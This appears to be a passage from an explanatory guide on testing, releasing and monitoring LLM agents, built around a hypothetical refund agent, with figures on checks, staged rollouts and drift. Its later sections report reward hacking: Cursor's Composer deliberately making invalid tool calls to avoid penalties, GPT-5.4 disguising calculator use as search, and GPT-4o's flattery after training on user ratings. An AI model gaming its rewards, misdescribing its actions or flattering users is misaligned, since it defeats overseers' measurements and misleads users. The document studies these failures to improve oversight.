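The last two rows could describe the same judge. Suppose the team tests the judge on all 200 wrong changes and it accepts 60 of them, or 30%. At that rate, it would accept 18 of the 60 that got past the tests. But it could have accepted 42 of those 60 and only 18 of the 140 that the tests caught. Its overall rate would still be 30%, but more than twice as many errors would reach the website.

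This is likely to happen when some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because the first check removes the easy ones. The team should therefore measure the judge on wrong changes that have already passed the tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends measuring how often a check accepts the system's actual errors.

Using more checks of the same kind soon adds little, as with Kohli's nine judges. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives a theoretical example in which half of the outputs are right, every right output passes, and each check misses 30% of errors on average. With five independent checks, 99.8% of the outputs that pass all of them would be right. If the checks' verdicts on wrong outputs have a moderate correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to 95.3%, and ten checks raise it only to 98.2%.

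An extra check can increase the share of errors among accepted outputs. It reduces that share only if it accepts the remaining correct outputs at a higher rate than the remaining errors. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct changes must accept fewer than 90% of the errors that passed the tests. Even then, it would reject 78 correct changes here.

When a change must pass every check, the order of the checks affects how many changes each one has to examine, but not which changes get through, provided each check gives the same verdict in any order. If the tests run first, the judge reads 844 changes instead of 1,000. This reduction matters more when a person does the last check.

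### When to accept an output

Whether 5.6% is too many wrong changes depends on what a mistake costs. Let $b$ be the benefit of accepting a right output, $l$ the loss from accepting a wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the output is right. Both amounts are relative to rejecting it. Accepting is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,l > 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{l}{l+b}$$

Suppose a right change is worth £100 to the shop and a wrong one costs £2,000. The threshold for release is then 2,000/2,100, or 95.2%. If the judge misses 30% of the errors that pass the tests, 97.5% of accepted changes are right, and the shop should release them. If it misses 70%, only 94.4% are right, and the shop would lose money by releasing them. The shop breaks even if the judge misses 59%.

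The average can hide important differences between kinds of change. Changes to a page's wording may nearly always be right, while changes to payments are wrong more often and cost more when they are. If the shop has enough data, it should estimate $p$, $b$ and $l$ separately for each kind.

Having someone review accepted outputs again is also worthwhile when the average loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the review. That average is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors the reviewer would catch and by the loss from each error. If 5.6% of accepted changes are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents an average loss of about £90 per change. A £20 review is then good value, provided the reviewer rejects few correct changes.

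### Releasing in stages

The shop can reduce the loss itself by releasing a change to a few customers first and undoing it if something goes wrong, which programmers call a rollback. Suppose 5% of customers get the change first, and the shop detects 90% of wrong changes at this stage. If the loss grows with the number of customers affected, with a share $s$ in the first stage and a probability $d$ of detection, the expected loss from a wrong change becomes

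$$l\,\big[s + (1-d)(1-s)\big]$$

For the shop this is £2,000 × (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or £290. The threshold falls from 95.2% to 290/390, or 74%. The table shows the total gain or loss from releasing every accepted change, leaving out the cost of running the checks and the delay.

| Checks | Release to everyone at once | Release in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | −£41,600 | £61,000 |
| Tests, and a judge that misses 70% of remaining errors | −£13,400 | £58,400 |
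| Tests, and a judge that misses 30% of remaining errors | £34,600 | £65,300 |

With a staged release, the weaker judge does more harm than good, because rejecting 78 correct changes loses more than catching 18 errors saves. The £20 review would also no longer pay for itself. When mistakes cost little to undo, a team can check less before the release, as long as it monitors the changes closely afterwards.

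This calculation assumes that the shop detects 90% of wrong changes in time. If it detected only half, the expected loss would be £1,050 and the threshold 91%. Rare faults are harder to detect. If the first stage covers 500 requests, a fault that affects one request in 100 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 39% chance. Someone must also notice the fault when it appears. A customer might complain about a wrong total the same day, but many bugs take much longer to notice.

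The team should decide what will happen at each stage before it sees the results. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that promotes a new version, holds it or rolls it back, depending on five measures. In the case study, the measure that tracked whether answers had the required evidence was the best at revealing severe regressions. For the refund agent, the shop might promote a version after 500 requests with no more complaints than before, hold it if there have been too few requests to tell, and roll it back after a single payment larger than the customer's order. El Filali and Bedar add that teams should keep the thresholds and grading rules as evidence, so that someone can later find out why they released a version.

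### Where a person has to decide

A rollback restores the old software, but it doesn't recover money that the agent has paid to a fraudster or undo advice that a customer has followed. For such harm, a staged release only limits the number of people affected. If a mistake could cost £1 million and a correct action is worth £100, the agent has to be right about 99.99% of the time to break even. Showing that with trials alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and few teams can run that many.

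Limiting what the agent can do is often easier. The shop could let it pay refunds of up to £100 and require an employee to approve anything larger. An employee should also make the decision when the judge returns "cannot assess" or when the checks conflict on something expensive. Requests unlike anything in the suite should go to an employee too, because the measured error rates may not apply to them. Sending every request to an employee would recreate the overload at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

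Someone also has to choose the values of $l$ and $b$. The shop receives most of the benefit from an automated refund agent, while a customer wrongly refused a refund bears much of the loss. If the shop counts only its own losses, the formula will favor releasing an agent that treats some customers badly. No test or judge can determine how much weight those customers deserve, so a named person should set the values and answer for them. That person also needs the authority to stop a release even when its scores are good, as they were for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

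## Feeding outcomes back into the checks and the system

After the online shop's refund agent has run for a few months, the shop begins to learn which refunds were right. It can use this knowledge to make its checks more accurate or to improve the agent. These two uses can interfere with each other, because an agent adjusted to satisfy a check will do better on that check whether or not its refunds have improved.

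### Comparing verdicts with outcomes

The shop can learn little from a complaint that arrives in August if nobody can tell which reply caused it. For every reply, the shop should therefore save the text, the customer's message, the order record as it stood at the time, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. It should also save each check's version and verdict, and any score behind the verdict in case it later wants to move the threshold. It can then use the order number to link the reply to later outcomes.

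The shop should decide beforehand what counts as a bad outcome, such as having to correct the refund within 60 days. Otherwise, staff will probably look harder for faults in replies they already distrust.

Suppose the agent drafted 1,000 replies in March. A model judge accepted 800, and the shop sent them. The shop can't see how customers would have reacted to the other 200, so experts graded a random 50 of them. By June the records look like this:

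| Judge's verdict | Right | Wrong | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (all 800) | 684 | 36 | 80 |
| Rejected (random 50 of 200) | 10 | 40 | 0 |

If the disputed replies turn out like the rest, 40 of the 800 accepted replies were wrong. That number may be too low, since customers are more likely to dispute a refund when the shop has made a mistake. If all 80 disputed replies were wrong, it would be 116. Each graded rejection represents four rejected replies, so about 40 of the rejected replies were right and 160 were wrong. On these estimates, the judge accepted 760 of about 800 right replies, a sensitivity of 95%, and rejected 160 of about 200 wrong ones, a specificity of 80%.

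If the shop had measured a specificity of 90% before the release, it would have expected to send 20 wrong replies, but it sent about twice as many. The 95% interval for the new specificity runs from about 74% to 86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

It helps to write down the expected numbers before the outcomes arrive. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, regenerated one response in each with the new model, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts from these counts before looking at the figures from real use, and applied the same graders to both.

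Over several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, though they were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Comparing forecasts with real figures also can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders don't recognise, because it would be missing from both.

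### Finding out why a check was wrong

Next, someone should read the 36 wrong replies the judge accepted and some of the right ones it rejected. The errors may have several causes.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed a visible fault | The reply promised £52.40 instead of £42.50 | Compare the amounts in code |
| The judge lacked a fact | Staff had already paid the refund by phone | Add phone refunds to the order record |
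| The standard left something out | The reply told the customer to post a damaged battery | Add a criterion |
| The outcome record was wrong | Staff logged a late parcel as a refund error | Correct the record |
| Nobody could have known | The customer's bank account closed the next day | None |

People tend to blame the system first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which coding agents rebuild old software. While constructing and auditing the tasks, the researchers found 28 defects in their own checks. In all but one case, they had initially blamed the model. Of the 28 defects, 24 rejected correct work and only two let incorrect work through. (As with other audits that begin with failures, this one may have missed faults of the second kind.)

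If an incident reveals a real fault, the team should add a permanent test for it. In a guide to testing coding agents, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for the incident write the test and that companies track how long this takes.

In Anthropic's example of a permanent test, an insurer's agent has to add a log of requests about claims. One line of the agent's instructions forbids logging whole responses, because they can contain personal information. If somebody deletes this line to shorten the instructions, an existing script still passes, because it checks only fields labelled as personal. But a test written for this task catches a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field. The test starts from the code from before the original change, and the agent's copy of the project doesn't include the tests.

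The shop could add several variations of each incident, with different products and amounts. If it tests only the original case, someone may fix that case without fixing the underlying fault.

The shop should keep these tests separate from the random sample it uses to measure the judge. Adding every known miss to that sample would make the judge look much worse than it is. After changing the judge, the shop should measure its sensitivity and specificity again on new outputs.

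Showing a model judge its past mistakes may not help. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) gave a judge a record of its earlier scores for computer programs and the results of running them, and its scores became less accurate. A small statistical model that adjusted the judge's scores using features of the code and the same kind of results cut the average error by 59%, but it didn't reliably help the judge pick better programs.

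### Telling what has changed

If the judge's average score falls in July, the agent may have got worse, the judge may have become stricter, or customers may have started asking harder questions. The shop can distinguish these causes by changing the agent, the judge and the questions one at a time.

| What the shop reruns | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|
| The current judge on old, saved replies | The judge has changed |
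| The current agent on old requests, with a fixed judge | The agent has changed |
| The old agent on new requests, with a fixed judge | The requests have changed |

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the first comparison. People label a fixed set of outputs before monitoring starts, and the current judge regrades them at regular intervals, mixed in with new outputs. The repeated grades show changes in the judge but not in the product, just as repeated outputs reveal drift in human graders.

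Repeating an ordinary statistical test as results arrive raises too many false alarms, as it does when deciding whether to stop a trial early. In Li's experiments, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a bet against the claim that the judge hasn't changed. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, no matter how often anyone checks the total, so reaching £20 is good evidence that the judge has changed.

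Li tried the method on two real changes. It detected a switch to a different Gemini model in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, provided it waited for up to 300 more items first. If the product and the judge change at about the same time, the method identifies the judge as the cause. The team should then regrade recent outputs with the old judge, in case the product has got worse too.

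The second comparison needs realistic old requests. Descript, which makes video-editing software, replays real users' projects each time it changes models. This takes less than six hours, according to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026).

OpenAI used a version of the third comparison to explain its forecasting errors. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their simulation on both older conversations and its own recent ones. The difference between the two results showed how much of the error came from changes in what users asked. The rest came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from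 one model to the next. A team that compares one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the release.

### Improving the system

Changing the prompt is the quickest way to act on outcomes and the easiest to undo. But a prompt that fixes one fault can cause another. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations in which a model might flatter the user or give in to pressure, and 110 in which the user deserved agreement or support. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the first group from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised it on the second from 0.9% to 15.5%. The shop would have missed this side effect if it had tested only for flattery.

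Alternatively, the shop can generate several outputs and use a check to select one. This leaves the model unchanged but costs more per request, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a check flags 100 answers, and 60 of them are wrong. If a second attempt fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 40% of the right ones, the shop gains 12 right answers and loses 16. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt gained only 8 right answers out of 1,319 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

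Training on the signal can change the system much more. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests code as programmers type. Cursor, the company behind it, trained the model on which suggestions people accepted. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

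$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it is worth showing only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before but had far fewer bad ones to reject.

By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company gives no margins of error, and surviving edits, like merges, are only an early signal.

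Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards, getting no score where it would probably have gotten a bad one. Cursor had been discarding cases where the agent used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor started counting those calls as failures. Composer also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward for edits after noticing that Composer was making far fewer of them. The refund shop would create the same kind of gap if it trained only on settled cases and ignored disputes.

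Random errors in a check can do more harm when the check is used to select answers than when it is used to train the model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same faulty checks to select a small model's answers to school mathematics questions and to train the model. When Hou reversed a random 10% of verdicts, choosing from 32 answers kept only 57% of the gain that a perfect check would have given. Training kept 91% in one run and 106% in another, so it lost nothing measurable. Random errors tend to average out over many training examples, but a single error can determine which answer is selected.

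Training did much worse when the check measured the wrong thing. When Hou rewarded only the format of the answer, the model used the right format 97% of the time, but training kept only 30% and 16% of the gain in accuracy, and selection kept almost none.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are right, and a check accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the check accepts 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted attempts are right. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts an attempt, its final result will be right 69% of the time, no matter how many attempts that takes.

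Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and $w$ the chance that it is wrong and passes. With up to $N$ attempts, the chance of ending with a right result is

$$\frac{a}{a+w}\left[1-(1-a-w)^N\right]$$

Here $a$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045.

| Attempts allowed | Right result | Wrong result | Nothing passes |
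|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 31% | 0% |

More attempts produce more right results, but also more wrong ones that pass the check. Halving the false-acceptance rate would raise the limit from 69% to 82%. False rejections affect the limit too. If the check accepted only half of the right attempts, the limit would fall to 53%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false rejections only slow the search down, but this is true only if no wrong attempts pass.

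The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, an agent retries most on tasks it can't do. Suppose that on half of the tasks 50% of attempts are right, the other half are impossible for the agent, and the check still accepts 5% of wrong attempts. If the first attempt passes, it is 87% likely to be right. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the fifth is only 38% likely to be right, because the task is probably one of the impossible ones.

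| Attempt that passes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is right | 87% | 80% | 69% | 54% | 38% |

If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the shop should accept only results that are at least 67% likely to be right. In this example, the agent should stop after three attempts and pass the task to a person.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check. The more attempts a model had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong, and model judges underestimated how often this happened. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if attempts were free. Some weaker models couldn't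 match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. These models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose wrong outputs sometimes pass the check.

Asking more judges doesn't always help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote makes the accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. This happened on those problems but not on a set of science questions.

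### Choosing the highest score

A system can generate many outputs and choose the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first pass. A September 2026 simulation by Reddy M and Karmakar measured how much this helps when the scores are imperfect. The outputs' true quality and scores each followed a bell curve, and the correlation between them was 0.5. With 4,096 outputs, choosing the highest-scoring one captured 50.2% of the gain from choosing the one that was actually best.

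In the mathematical model, the highest of 4,096 scores is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top-scoring candidate's expected true quality is half as far above the mean, or 1.8 standard deviations. A perfect check could reach the same expected quality with fewer than 20 candidates.

The "half" applies only to this model. When the researchers searched for computer programs instead, a check with a correlation of about 0.5 found programs 32% as good as those a perfect check found among 4,096 candidates. A real model judge with a correlation of 0.12 reached 74% with 32 candidates, because it was good at recognising the best ones. A team should therefore test the whole selection process rather than infer its value from a correlation.

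In a simpler version of the program search, selecting from more candidates eventually made the results worse. True quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell sharply by 2,048, while the check's scores kept rising. With enough candidates, some got high scores because of the check's mistakes, and selection picked them out, even though nobody had designed them to deceive the check.

Training on a fixed check can do more damage. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model to write short programs, using as the check a simple statistical model that scored the code without running it. They compared keeping the check fixed with updating it every 25 training steps from a sample of 10% of the new programs. All figures below run from 0 to 1.

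| Reward used for training | Final score from that reward | Final score from running the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Check updated with a model judge's opinions | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Check updated with results from running programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the fixed check, the programs improved at first, then became very short and almost useless, although the check gave them the highest scores in the table. Updating the check with real results prevented most of this and used about a tenth of the resources needed to run everything. The judge's opinions helped less because they were often wrong. The researchers had also hoped that the check's measured error would show when its scores were becoming misleading, but it didn't. These are single runs with a deliberately weak check, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger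 systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem got through OpenAI's release process in the April update to GPT-4o. The update trained the model on users' ratings and changed its memory and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later said that together they had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

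The offline evaluations that had looked good covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, people liked the new model and were more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with current and former employees.

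Some expert testers objected to the ChatGPT update. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before but hadn't told its testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users. OpenAI released the update despite these warnings and later called this the wrong decision.

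The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also too flattering, and that OpenAI had wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing a new version only with the last one can hide a fault that both share. A direct test for flattery would have helped, and it was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

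Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even when A/B results were good. The company also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Tests for flattery need to cover whole conversations. In *FIGS*, 94% of the flattery failures came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests would have missed nearly all of them.

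### Keeping the checks useful

A team that trains a model on a check should first look for ways to exploit the check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends scoring a varied set of outputs whose true quality is known, then measuring how often the check gives the worse of two outputs a higher score and whether its scores are too high or too low overall. One check couldn't detect padding, so it scored explanations that cited everything above more precise ones. When the researchers trained a model on it, the check gave nearly perfect scores, but the true quality of the outputs lagged behind those scores.

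The shop should also withhold some tasks from everyone who adjusts the agent, and from the agent's training data. Suppose it tries 20 prompts that each give correct answers 80% of the time, and tests each on a different random set of 100 tasks. The highest score will average about 87%, purely by luck. Testing the highest-scoring prompt on the withheld tasks gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy. Once the shop has used those tasks to make further changes, it needs to replace them with recent cases.

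Experts also need to keep labelling new outputs, because the agent's mistakes change as the shop fixes the old ones. They should label some of the outputs that the check scores highest, because selection and training favour outputs that the check overrates. In Reddy M and Karmakar's program searches, 300 labels chosen this way improved the check more than 3,000 random ones. The advantage disappeared with real code, so it seems sensible to divide the labels between high-scoring outputs and a random sample.

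Rotating checks makes it harder for the agent to adapt to any one of them. The shop could train the agent on one judge's scores and use a different judge to decide whether to release it. Since judges often miss the same errors, one of the checks should use other information, such as the payment records. The shop also needs to keep its fixed set of labelled replies, or it can't tell whether a lower score comes from the agent or the new check.

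Finally, someone should audit a random sample of the replies the shop sends, including those with perfect scores. If 300 audited replies contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. If the audit finds many more mistakes than the judge's measured error rates predict, the shop should stop training on the judge's scores until it knows why.
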